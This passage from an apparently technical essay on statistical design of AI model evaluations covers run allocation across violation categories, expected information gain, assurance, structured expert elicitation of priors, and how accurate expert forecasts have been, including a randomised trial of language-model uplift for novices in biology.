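| D-criterion | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |

For the average rate, the planner averages p(1−p) instead, which requires numerical integration. Uncertainty about the weapons rate raises that category's allocation under both of the first two goals. When estimating the average rate, the planner adds weapons runs in case the weapons rate is much higher than expected, which would add a lot to the variance of the average. When estimating the log-odds, it adds them in case the weapons rate is much lower, which would make the log-odds hard to estimate.

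Differences in σ between categories affect the allocation most. If σ were 2 for all three categories, the allocation for the log-odds would be 258, 651 and 2,091, close to the 313, 657 and 2,030 from point guesses.

### Where the large-sample formula fails

The variance formula for log-odds assumes that the evaluator will see at least several violations in each category. With a weapons rate of 0.5% and 283 runs, there is a 24% chance of seeing none, which would make the estimated log-odds minus infinity. A common fix is to add a small pseudo-count. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which uses Neyman allocation to divide human checks among groups of model outputs, adds half a success and half a failure to each group's count. Otherwise, a group whose checks all had the same result would get an estimated variance of zero and lose its share of later checks.

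A wide prior makes the problem worse, because the average of 1/(p(1−p)) depends mostly on very small rates. For weapons in the example, the average is 1,472, compared with a value of 201 at the centre of the prior. The rates that contribute most to the average are around 1 in 11,000, and at that rate 2,480 runs would find no violations about four times in five. The formula therefore allocates runs to weapons largely to measure rates that are too low for the budget to measure. With σ equal to 3 for weapons, it would allocate about 2,830 runs.

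An evaluator can avoid this by deciding that all rates below some limit, say 1 in 1,000, count as the same result. In a more thorough approach, the evaluator simulates the whole evaluation by drawing rates from the prior, generating results, and analysing them as planned, then compares allocations by average error. *Bayesian Design of Experiments using Approximate Coordinate Exchange* (2015) compared designs found by simulation with designs from large-sample formulas, for logistic models with 6 to 48 runs. With few runs, the designs found by simulation had up to 27% less expected posterior variance than the Bayesian D-optimal design. An evaluation of agents that are expensive to run could easily be that small. With thousands of runs in categories where violations are common, the large-sample formulas are adequate.

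### Expected information gain

Fisher information does not account for what the evaluator already knows. If a category's violation rate is known for certain to be 50%, one more run in that category has the maximum Fisher information but cannot improve the estimate of that rate.

In 1956 Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure that does take prior knowledge into account. He built it on Claude Shannon's *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a quantity with possible values of probability q_1, q_2 and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ q_k·log₂ q_k. It is 0 for a certainty and 1 for a fair coin. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the average fall in the entropy of the unknown θ once the results y are in:

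EIG = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)].

The average is over all the results the prior predicts. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that it equals the *mutual information* between θ and y, a symmetric measure of how much each reveals about the other. The planner can therefore also calculate it as the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the rate were known.

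If an evaluator thinks a category's violation rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the chance of a violation on the next run is 10.5%, and the entropy of that result is 0.485 bits. If the rate were known, the entropy would be 0.081 bits at 1% and 0.722 bits at 20%, or 0.401 on average. The run's expected information gain is the difference, 0.083 bits. For the category known to be at 50%, the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

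Lindley meant the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Bernardo justified it using decision theory in 1979.

An evaluator who uses expected information gain must still choose which quantity to learn about. In the three-category example, once each category has enough runs, the remaining uncertainty about each log-odds is close to a normal distribution, whose entropy is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. The total entropy then depends on the run counts only through −½·Σ log n_i, which is smallest at equal shares. Maximizing information about all three log-odds therefore gives each category close to 1,000 runs, and the prior no longer affects the allocation, just as under the D-criterion. Maximizing information about the average rate alone gives something close to Neyman allocation.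 The separate category rates are then what *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* calls nuisance parameters, which the model needs but the experimenter doesn't want to learn about.

### The chance of a conclusive result

Many evaluations have to end in a decision, and a planner may then care less about the variance of an estimate than about the chance that the results settle the question. Suppose the evaluator compares an old and a new model and expects the new one's violation rate to be higher by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.02 on the difference. A two-sided 5% test declares a difference when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.039, from zero. If the true difference is exactly 0.05, the chance of this is

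Φ((0.05 − 0.039)/0.02) = Φ(0.54) = 71%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below z. This is the test's *power* at 0.05.

The evaluator doesn't know that the difference is 0.05. If the prior is a bell curve centred there with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate will vary around 0.05 for two reasons, the error of the evaluation and the uncertainty about the truth. Its standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.02²) = 0.054, and the chance that the test finds the new model worse is

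Φ((0.05 − 0.039)/0.054) = Φ(0.20) = 58%.

Statisticians call this average of the power over the prior *assurance*. The chance of a significant result in the other direction is a further 5%, so an evaluator who would count either result as conclusive has an assurance of 63%.

*Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) credits the idea of assurance to Spiegelhalter and colleagues and the name to O'Hagan and colleagues. Spiegelhalter and Freedman had proposed a version in 1986. In *Assurance in clinical trial design* (2005), O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell argued that planners should often choose the sample size, and perhaps other features of a trial, to reach a desired assurance instead of a desired power.

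Power and assurance can give very different budgets. Raising the power to 80% at a difference of 0.05 takes about 26% more runs. Raising the assurance of finding the new model worse to 80% takes about 25 times as many, because the evaluator must then be able to detect most of the small differences that the prior allows. The assurance can't exceed 84% on any budget, because the prior gives a 16% probability that the new model is no worse than the old one. *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2023) warns of the same ceiling. An evaluator who finds a low ceiling shouldn't respond by buying more runs, because the ceiling depends on the prior.

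Authors also differ on what counts as success. Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials* that Spiegelhalter and Freedman counted a significant result only if the treatment really was better, whereas O'Hagan and colleagues counted every significant result, including false positives. Kunzmann and colleagues suggest that a company with a short horizon may be content with any significant result, while a regulator will want only correct ones. In the example, the probabilities of success under the two definitions differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. The gap widens if a result counts as correct only when the true difference is large enough to matter, as Kunzmann and colleagues require.

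### Allocating runs for a decision

A decision can call for an allocation unlike any of those above. Suppose the evaluator needs to know whether the violation rate in each of the three categories is above or below 1%. If the expected rates are right, a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of a conclusive result needs 5 runs for insults, about 110 for phishing and about 2,000 for weapons, which leaves nearly 900 of the 3,000 runs unused. But the number for weapons depends heavily on the expected rate. If the true rate is 0.8% instead of 0.5%, the test needs about 14,000 runs. Assurance averages the chance of a conclusive result over both possibilities, and may show that the budget is unlikely to settle the question for weapons.

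Minimising the variance doesn't necessarily give the best chance of a conclusive result. Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the estimated difference between two rates, and many statisticians have believed that it therefore has the greatest power. *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) disputes that inference, and notes that equal allocation doesn't require knowing the rates.

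The difference can be large when an evaluator stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, consider a developer who has to decide whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a tolerance. A second language model, acting as judge, predicts the result on every prompt, and people label some of the prompts to correct it. The scarce resource is human labels, but the allocation problem is the same. Neyman allocation assigns few labels to prompts where the judge is confident, because the expected variance there is low.

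The test works like a gambler who bets against the claim that the update brought no improvement and stops once the winnings reach a set multiple of the stake. The test controls the error rate only if no possible label can leave the gambler in debt. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a certain prompt correctly. The label could still contradict the judge, and because the method divides the judge's error by the small probability of having picked that prompt, this one label would count very heavily against the bet. The gambler therefore has to keep every bet small, so the evidence builds up slowly even if the judge is never wrong.

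Zhou and colleagues instead set each prompt's probability of being labeled at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. Their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two datasets. With a judge that was right 99.9% of the time, Neyman allocation took more labels than with one that was right 93.3% of the time.

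## Obtaining a prior from experts

The evaluator in the three-category example expected violation rates of 30%, 5% and 0.5% and gave each guess a width. In a real evaluation, the obvious people to ask for these numbers are those who have tested similar models. In *prior elicitation*, an analyst questions experts in a structured way and turns their answers into a probability distribution. O'Hagan (2018) accepts that such judgements are subjective but argues that people should make them as carefully and scientifically as they can.

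Few analysts routinely elicit priors from experts. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to methods that work only for particular models, software that doesn't fit into the usual tools, and a lack of convincing success stories. In AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists elicitation among the unsolved problems and notes how hard it is to get well-calibrated numbers from experts. It focuses on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where an estimate may go unchecked for years. An evaluator planning a test has an easier job, because the evaluation will soon show how accurate the experts' estimates of the violation rates were.

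### The procedure

The people who know most about a model often have a stake in the result. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe questioning three specialists for a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three had worked on the test, and two had helped write the trial's grant application. An AI evaluator who asks the developer's own testers has the same problem and can add outsiders to the panel. Asking every expert what evidence they have seen and what they stand to gain, before eliciting any numbers, also helps. If the evaluator uses the prior only for planning, an over-optimistic expert can waste runs but can't lower the published violation rate.

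The questions should be about things an expert could observe. The weight of a star has a meaning outside any statistical model, as Mikkola and colleagues point out, but many coefficients, such as an effect of 0.7 in log-odds, have a meaning only within their model. A tester can, however, estimate from experience how many of 1,000 phishing requests a model would comply with. Sándor and Wedel had another reason for asking marketing managers about shares of customers. The same normal distribution over a coefficient implies different shares depending on how the analyst codes the attributes, but a belief about shares doesn't depend on the coding.

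An effect depends on two rates, so the analyst should ask the expert for the second rate assuming the first is known. Suppose an expert thinks that a model complies with 1–20% of plain phishing requests and with 3–45% of the same requests inside a fictional story. If the analyst treats the two ranges as independent and subtracts, the story's effect ranges from −1.1 to 3.4 in log-odds. This range includes negative effects, even though the expert may be sure that stories raise the rate. It is better to ask, "If 50 of 1,000 plain requests succeed, how many of those 1,000 would succeed inside a story?" An answer of 100 to 200 puts the effect between about 0.75 and 1.56.

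Analysts ask for the range before the central value. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a widely used protocol, the expert gives a minimum and a maximum, then the median (the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below), then the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. This order is meant to counter overconfidence and anchoring, the tendency for later estimates to stay too close to the first. An expert who starts with "about 5%" is likely to set limits too close to 5%. Some analysts instead use the *roulette method*, in which experts place chips in bins to build a histogram.

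The analyst then shows the experts what their answers imply. Williams and colleagues wrote a program that fitted a curve to each expert's numbers and ran two checks. The first multiplied two of the expert's probabilities to get the share of patients whom the existing test would miss at first and detect six months later, which the expert had not been asked to estimate. If that share looked wrong, the program suggested which answers to change. The second drew 100 imaginary patients, coloured by test result, so that the expert could see whether the picture looked familiar.

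Once the expert is satisfied, the analyst converts the range to log-odds. If L and U are the log-odds of the lower and upper limits and the expert means them as a 95% range, a normal curve has

μ = (L + U)/2 and σ = (U − L)/3.92,

because 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations on either side of its centre. The stated median serves as a check. If its log-odds lie far from μ, the expert's belief is lopsided, and the analyst should use another curve or ask again.

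### Combining experts and widening the result

Suppose one expert puts the phishing rate at 1–8% and another at 5–40%. The simplest way to combine them is the *linear pool*, which averages the two probability distributions with equal or unequal weights. The *logarithmic pool* raises each distribution to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Sándor and Wedel used a third method, which takes the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits.

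| Method | Median rate | 95% range | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert alone | 2.9% | 1–8% | 0.55 |
| Second expert alone | 15.8% | 5–40% | 0.65 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 6.0% | 2–17% | 0.59 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.5% | 1.2–35% | 1.10 |
| Outermost limits | 7.6% | 1–40% | 1.07 |

The logarithmic pool is no wider than a single expert's range, even though the experts disagree about almost everything, and it is centred on a rate that both consider unlikely. Williams and colleagues warn of this and of a worse case, in which the pool assigns zero probability to a value because any one expert does. The linear pool and the range between the experts' outermost limits both get wider when experts disagree, which is what a planner wants.

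Neither helps if the experts share a mistake. Two experts who both say 1–8% produce a pooled range of 1–8%, however wrong they are. Shared mistakes seem common, since Williams and colleagues cite an analysis in which 93% of the elicitation studies had correlations of at least 0.67 between experts' errors. Experts' ranges also tend to miss the truth more often than the experts expect. The last step is therefore to widen the combined prior. One way is to treat a stated 95% range as an 80% range, which multiplies σ by about 1.5.

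### Structured protocols

Several protocols specify how experts may influence one another and how to combine their answers into one prior. Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five of them for use in healthcare decisions. Three of these show the main differences.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How one prior emerges | Scoring against known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator | Experts agree on a curve | No, only a practice question |
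| Cooke's method | None needed | Weighted linear pool | Yes, and the scores set the weights |
| Delphi | Anonymous feedback over several rounds | Experts revise towards one another | No |

In SHELF, experts first give their answers individually, then see and discuss everyone's curves. The facilitator asks them to agree on what a rational impartial observer would conclude after hearing the discussion, so an expert can accept a curve without giving up their own position. The University of Sheffield publishes the documents and software, and says SHELF needs only trivial changes to work with a single expert.

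Cooke's method, also called the Classical Method, tests the experts. Each expert gives ranges for the answers to a set of *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. A calibration score measures how closely the share of true answers inside an expert's ranges matches the share that should be there. An information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2, the products are 0.5 and 0.1. The first expert gets 83% of the weight, even though the second gave narrower ranges.

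The scores rest on little data. Williams and colleagues used ten seed questions, because more would have taken too much of the experts' time. They quote one estimate that the method needs more than ten questions to work well, and another that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibrations takes 1,546 judgements. Weighting the experts equally avoids the problem and has often done about as well.

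The Delphi method keeps the experts apart. *Had enough of experts?* (2024), which tests language models as experts, describes it as a series of rounds in which participants give quartiles, see the others' anonymous answers, and revise their own. This removes the pressure to agree with a senior colleague, but it gives experts less chance to discover why they disagree.

In the motor neurone study, one specialist gave very different answers from the others on the four seed questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. When the three specialists discussed these questions, their views moved closer together, so the disagreement may have come from the scale and not from a difference of medical opinion. In either case, a scoring rule lowers the expert's weight on every question, including those the expert understood.

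Williams and colleagues compared the methods on the ten seed questions, calculating Cooke's weights for each question from the other nine. Cooke's method gave the most accurate central estimates. SHELF did best on two scores that also take the spread into account, and equal weights did about as well as Cooke's method on both. The comparison is somewhat biased towards SHELF, because the experts had already answered the same questions once and saw the anonymised answers before discussing them. The study is also too small, with three experts and ten questions, to establish which protocol is best.

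### The Groningen sports-club study

In their 2001 paper, Sándor and Wedel tried elicitation on a real product, a new student membership card that the sports centre of the University of Groningen was considering. Based on interviews with managers and students, they chose five attributes, including price, clubs and activities, with three levels each.

Two managers took part in the elicitation. For each level of each attribute, they estimated what percentage of students would choose a card with that level if every possible card were on offer. They drew their beliefs on paper as curves over the possible percentages, received feedback on the lower and upper bounds, and could try again. The condition that every card is on offer makes the conversion to coefficients simple. In a multinomial logit model, the other attributes then cancel out, and the share of students choosing level l depends only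 on that attribute's three coefficients:

π_l = exp(β_l) / (exp(β_1) + exp(β_2) + exp(β_3)).

If the coefficients of an attribute sum to zero, each β_l is the logarithm of π_l minus the average of the three logarithms. Expected shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give coefficients of 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. The managers' percentages did not have to add up to 100, because multiplying all the shares by the same number does not change the coefficients.

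The managers broadly agreed, but their bounds differed. Sándor and Wedel took the outermost bounds and, because people tend to be overconfident, treated them as covering only 95% of the probability. They fitted normal curves to these ranges, drew shares from the curves, and converted each draw to coefficients. The resulting sample was the prior for their Bayesian design.

For comparison, they built a point-guess design with the same search algorithm, using coefficients they considered intuitive instead of the managers' answers. Each design had 15 choice sets of two cards. They put all 30 sets in random order in one questionnaire and got usable answers from 58 marketing undergraduates who already held a card. Because every student answered both designs, differences between groups of students can't explain the results.

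The Bayesian design had a D-error of 0.27, 13% lower than the point-guess design's 0.31. Its standard errors were 30–50% lower for eight of the ten coefficients and the same or slightly larger for the other two. On choice sets held back from the estimation, the expected squared error of its predicted choices was 22% lower.

The 13% lower D-error and the 30–50% lower standard errors look hard to reconcile. A 13% lower D-error means 13% fewer students for the same joint precision. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of students, so lowering one by 30% through recruitment alone takes about twice as many students, and lowering it by 50% takes four times as many. Eight such reductions seem worth far more than a 13% saving in students.

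Correlation between the estimates probably explains this. The D-error measures the volume of the region where all ten coefficients plausibly lie together. If two estimates are strongly correlated, each can be very uncertain while some combination of them is well known, which makes the region long but thin. The point-guess design could therefore have large standard errors and still give a fairly small volume. Some of the gap may also arise because standard errors in a logit model depend on the estimates, which differed between the two designs. A planner who wants to report each coefficient separately gained more from the Bayesian design than the 13% suggests.

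Sándor and Wedel measured how far the students' coefficients lay from the managers' central values, and the distance was typical of errors with a standard deviation of 0.47 per coefficient. From simulations with true values scattered at random at that distance, they predicted that the Bayesian design would need about 35% fewer respondents. The observed reduction of 13% is a single outcome at the low end of what they expected.

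Two of the ten coefficients, one for clubs and one for price, fell well outside the managers' 95% intervals, which should miss about one in twenty. In both cases the managers expected a level to be less popular than the level it was compared with, but students preferred it. Asking for outermost bounds and reading them cautiously did not prevent these errors. The Bayesian design was still better, and the difference could have changed the product. The point-guess data suggested that students hardly cared which clubs the card offered, which would have favoured the cheapest option, while the Bayesian data showed a strong preference for one level.

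The point-guess design did not use the managers' answers, so the measured gain combines the benefits of using the managers' knowledge and accounting for their uncertainty. The study covers only one product, two managers and 58 students.

### Checking what a prior implies

A prior can be sensible for each effect separately and still imply strange predictions about combinations of effects. Kessels, Jones and colleagues (2008) argued in *Recommendations on the Use of Bayesian Optimal Designs for Choice Experiments* that some priors in the literature were internally inconsistent for this reason. Kessels's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Designs for the Measurement of Consumer Preferences* (2006), gives an example with three attributes. The prior's centre gives the worst level of each attribute a utility of −1 and the best level a utility of +1. A product with the worst level of every attribute then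 has a utility of −3, and one with the best level of every attribute has +3, so the log-odds of choosing the worse product over the better one are −6, which is a probability of 0.25%.

The same prior gives every coefficient a standard deviation of 1. It therefore treats coefficients of zero, under which people choose each product half the time, as quite plausible, even though its central values imply near-certainty about which product wins. The distribution is mathematically valid, but the belief behind it is inconsistent, because few planners who are 99.75% sure in their central guess would also allow a 5% chance that most people prefer the worst product. Priors of this kind appear in two earlier papers that Kessels co-wrote and in Sándor and Wedel's simulations, but not in the Groningen study, where the managers supplied the numbers.

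According to Kessels, a planner who is extending or checking an earlier study can keep a definite centre and a small variance, both taken from that study's results. Kessels advises a planner without such results to move the centre closer to zero and allow a larger variance, but no larger than 1, because even that expresses a great deal of uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the range within two standard deviations of a 50% rate is 12–88%.

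To test the prior's centre, the planner calculates the choice probabilities for every pair of options and checks whether they match his or her beliefs. If the probabilities are too extreme, the planner moves the centre towards zero; if they are too close to even, the planner moves it away from zero. The planner then checks again. A quicker version checks only the best option against the worst. The probabilities for this pair become more extreme as the number of attributes grows. With coefficients of −1, the worse option wins 1.8% of the time with two two-level attributes and about 0.001% of the time with six.

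The check is easy to fail. Kessels's own demonstration used six two-level attributes with a prior centre of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The extreme pair in that design again has log-odds of 6, which gives the same 99.75% probability that she says is probably too confident.

Evaluators who assume that effects add in log-odds can make the same mistake. Suppose a plain request succeeds 1% of the time, and experts agree that a fictional story, a switch of language and a long conversation each add 1.5 to the log-odds. Any one of them raises the rate to 4.3%, which sounds modest, but all three together raise it to 48%. The analyst should show the experts that number and ask whether they believe it. If they don't, either the estimated effects are too large or the effects don't simply add.

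The demonstration also shows that the benefit of a reasonable prior depends on the true coefficients. When all six were −1.5, the Bayesian design was about 40% more efficient than the zero-effect design. When they were all zero, the zero-effect design was about 45% more efficient. The zero-effect design was also slightly more efficient, by less than 10%, when the coefficients equalled the centre of the Bayesian prior, because the Bayesian design averages over a wide prior. With one coefficient at −2, another at −0.5 and the rest at zero, the Bayesian design was more than twice as efficient.

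### A question sheet for the three categories

For the evaluation of insults, phishing and weapons, each expert should answer alone before any discussion. The sheet starts by naming the model and stating how a grader decides that an answer is a violation. It then asks:

1. What results have you seen for this model or similar ones, and do you have a stake in this one?
2. A previous model attempted a set of phishing requests whose results you haven't seen. How low and how high could its violation rate plausibly be, and what is your middle value?
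3. Imagine that the new model attempts 10,000 insult requests like those in the test, once each. What number of violations is so low that you would give only a 1 in 40 chance of seeing fewer?
4. What number is so high that you would give only a 1 in 40 chance of seeing more?
5. What number is as likely to be too high as too low?
6. Questions 3 to 5 again for phishing, and again for weapons.
7. If the insults rate came out at the top of your range, would you change your answers for phishing or weapons?

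Question 2 is a seed question, and a planner who wants to use Cooke's weights needs at least ten such questions. The large imaginary sample in question 3 keeps chance variation small, so the answers describe the underlying rate. The sheet should also show every number as a percentage, since the motor neurone study suggests that experts may make mistakes when the scale changes. Question 7 tests the assumption that knowing one category's rate doesn't help to predict another's.

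Suppose an expert's answers for weapons are 10, 250 and 50 violations, which means a range of 0.1–2.5% with a median of 0.5%. The log-odds are

ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91, ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66 and ln(0.005/0.995) = −5.29.

The range is lopsided as a percentage, extending 0.4 points below the median and 2 points above, but it is symmetric in log-odds, where the midpoint of the limits is −5.29 and matches the median to two decimal places. A normal curve in log-odds therefore fits the answers well. Its standard deviation is (6.91 − 3.66)/3.92 = 0.83.

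Before using the curve, the analyst tells the expert that it implies a 1 in 4 chance that the rate is below 0.3%, a 1 in 4 chance that it is above 0.9%, and a 1 in 5 chance that it is above 1%. An expert who thinks the last probability is too high should lower the upper limit.

The earlier allocation for the separate log-odds assumed a standard deviation of 2 for weapons and assigned that category 2,480 of the 3,000 runs. With a standard deviation of 0.83 and the other two priors unchanged, the allocation is about 270 runs for insults, 700 for phishing and 2,030 for weapons. If the analyst distrusts the expert's range and treats it as an 80% interval, the standard deviation rises to 1.27 and the weapons allocation rises to about 2,170.

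## How accurate experts' priors have been

In the Groningen study, two of the ten coefficients fell outside the managers' 95% intervals. To know how much to trust other experts, a planner needs a longer record of forecasts and results. Experts can get the central values wrong, rank the effects in the wrong order, or give ranges that are too narrow, and the damage depends on the type of error.

Suppose an evaluator divides the 3,000 runs among insults, phishing and weapons to estimate the average success rate, and experts expect rates of 30%, 5% and 0.5%. If the true rates are half as high, the allocation based on the experts' numbers gives a variance only 0.2% above the minimum, because the best shares depend almost entirely on the rates' relative sizes. If instead the experts have the order backwards, so that insults succeed 0.5% of the time and weapons requests 30%, the same allocation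 gives 4.3 times the minimum variance and about three times the variance of equal shares.

An error in the common level of the rates changes how many runs the evaluator needs. If the rates are half what was expected, each run gives only 50–60% as much information about the log-odds, so the same precision takes up to twice as many runs. If the experts' ranges are too narrow, the planner ends up with nearly the same design as one based on a point guess, while believing that the plan allows for uncertainty.

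### Forecasts of social science experiments

Researchers can post a planned study on the Social Science Prediction Platform and collect forecasts of its results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was a good predictor of the actual effect.

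Both findings can hold if experts exaggerate large and small effects in similar proportion. In that case

actual effect ≈ b × forecast effect,

with b somewhere between 0 and 1, and an evaluator can estimate b from earlier forecasts and results. If b were 0.5, a forecast that a fictional story adds 1.5 to the log-odds would become 0.75. For a request that succeeds 1% of the time without the story, the expected rate with it would fall from 4.3% to 2.1%. The correction matters more when effects add up. With three such effects together, the expected rate would fall from 48% to 8.7%. DellaVigna and Vivalt likewise shrink the forecasts, give more weight to accurate forecasters, and show how researchers can use the result to design experiments with more statistical power.

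They also found that academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but that experts in a study's own field did no better than the rest. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so an analyst who gives extra weight to the experts with the narrowest ranges may be favouring the less accurate ones. The calibration score in Cooke's method is meant to guard against this.

The Living Library's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* reports how often academic experts' forecasts identified which of two policies would have the larger effect on a given outcome. The 863 experts gave 9,295 forecasts for experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Individual experts chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Averaging the forecasts of 30 experts gave the correct choice 86% of the time.

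Averaging helped less than it would if the experts' errors were independent. Suppose each expert's forecast of the difference between two policies equals the true difference plus a normally distributed error. If an expert is right 65% of the time, the true difference is about 0.39 standard deviations of that error. Averaging 30 forecasts with independent errors would divide the error's standard deviation by √30, and the crowd would be right about 98% of the time. Either the experts share some of their mistakes, or some pairs of policies are so close that no crowd could reliably tell them apart.

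If shared mistakes explain the whole gap, they account for about a tenth of the variance in each expert's error. Five experts would then choose correctly about 77% of the time, and ten about 81%. A panel of five will probably rank the categories better than any one member would, but there is a real chance that it will put two neighbouring categories in the wrong order.

Showing experts a disappointing pilot result may not correct an optimistic forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes a study in which PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners forecast the results of a field trial. The researchers told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasters were too optimistic on average, and learning the pilot result changed their forecasts little. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to changing theirs. An analyst who has pilot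 data should therefore elicit the experts' beliefs first and then combine them with the data by calculation, instead of asking the experts to adjust their own forecasts.

The way a question is asked can also change the forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected forecasts for three studies while randomly varying the reference values, the units, how forecasters entered their answers and the slider limits. Most of these changes had little effect, but wider slider limits produced higher forecasts across the whole distribution. A slider that runs to 100% is therefore a poor way to ask about a behaviour that an expert has seen once in 200 attempts.

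### The wet-lab trial

Evaluators of AI models have also begun to collect forecasts, including forecasts of whether a language model can help an untrained person do laboratory work that could be misused. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

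To choose the number of participants, the researchers needed the success rates that they were about to measure. They assumed that 53% of the internet group would manage the cell culture, 58.5% the DNA assembly and 42% the virus production. They also assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and at virus production, which raises the chance of managing both from 22.3% to 32.1%. The chance of managing all three is then

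0.321 × 0.585 = 18.8%.

For the group with language models, they assumed 40.4%. The number of participants per group that gives a one-sided 5% test a 90% chance of detecting such a difference is about

(1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 8.57 × 0.393 / 0.0467 = 72,

and Hong and colleagues settled on about 75.

In the trial, 5 of the 76 participants with only the internet completed the core tasks (6.6%), compared with 4 of the 77 with language models (5.2%). The assumption about cell culture was nearly right, as 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at it, but the assumptions about the other two tasks were too optimistic. The planning figures implied that about 35% of those who succeeded at cell culture would also complete both of the others, and only 12% did. The success rate for a series of tasks is the product of the rates for each task given success on the earlier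 ones, so overestimating any of them inflates the overall estimate.

The low baseline would have weakened the trial even if the assumed effect had been correct. The assumed rise from 18.8% to 40.4% is an increase of 1.07 in log-odds. The same increase from the observed baseline of 6.6% gives 17.1%, and detecting that difference takes about 158 participants per group, more than twice as many as the assumed difference requires. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed baseline, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

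That wrong guess was expensive. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. He also considers the baseline one of the trial's main results, because people had disagreed sharply about what novices could do without AI.

### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate forecasts). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the outcome. The forecasts came too late to affect the number of participants, but they suggest how the trial would have looked to a planner who had them. For each pair of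 rates, the last column of the table gives the approximate chance of a significant result with 75 people per group if those rates were true.

| Source | Internet only | With language models | Difference in points | Effect in log-odds | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 1.07 | 91% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 1.00 | 76% |
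| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 0.78 | 45% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 0.44 | 36% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | −0.25 | |

A planner who thought the first four rows equally likely would have put the assurance at 62%, compared with about 90% from the planning figures alone. None of the four rows is extreme, but they differ enough to show that 150 participants might not settle the question.

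Whether the forecasters were wrong about the *effect* depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The median forecasts for the two groups were 15 percentage points apart, which the trial contradicts, since an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to +7 points. As a ratio, the same forecasts amount to 2.25 times as many successes with language models, which is within Hong and colleagues' 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, says the results give some confidence that there was no large effect. That is true of the number of extra people who would succeed, but with nine successes in total, the trial couldn't rule out a doubling from a very low base.

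The forecasts for each group's success rate were less accurate. For the group with language models, the median forecast of 27% was 1.9 higher than the result in log-odds. This is nearly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. For an expert whose central guess was 27%, a 95% range would have included the result only if the standard deviation was at least about 1 in log-odds. That is the largest standard deviation Kessels recommends for a coefficient in a choice experiment.

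Parry and colleagues found the superforecasters most accurate and the virologists least. But the virologists expected the smallest effect in log-odds. Their median forecasts of 40% and 30% give a ratio of 1.33, very close to the 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35) that Hong and colleagues later estimated with a statistical model that pools all the tasks. Although the virologists misjudged how hard the work is for novices, they may have judged the models' contribution rather well. The match could also be luck, since there were only 17 virologists. The gap between two medians also need not equal the median of the gaps that individuals expected.

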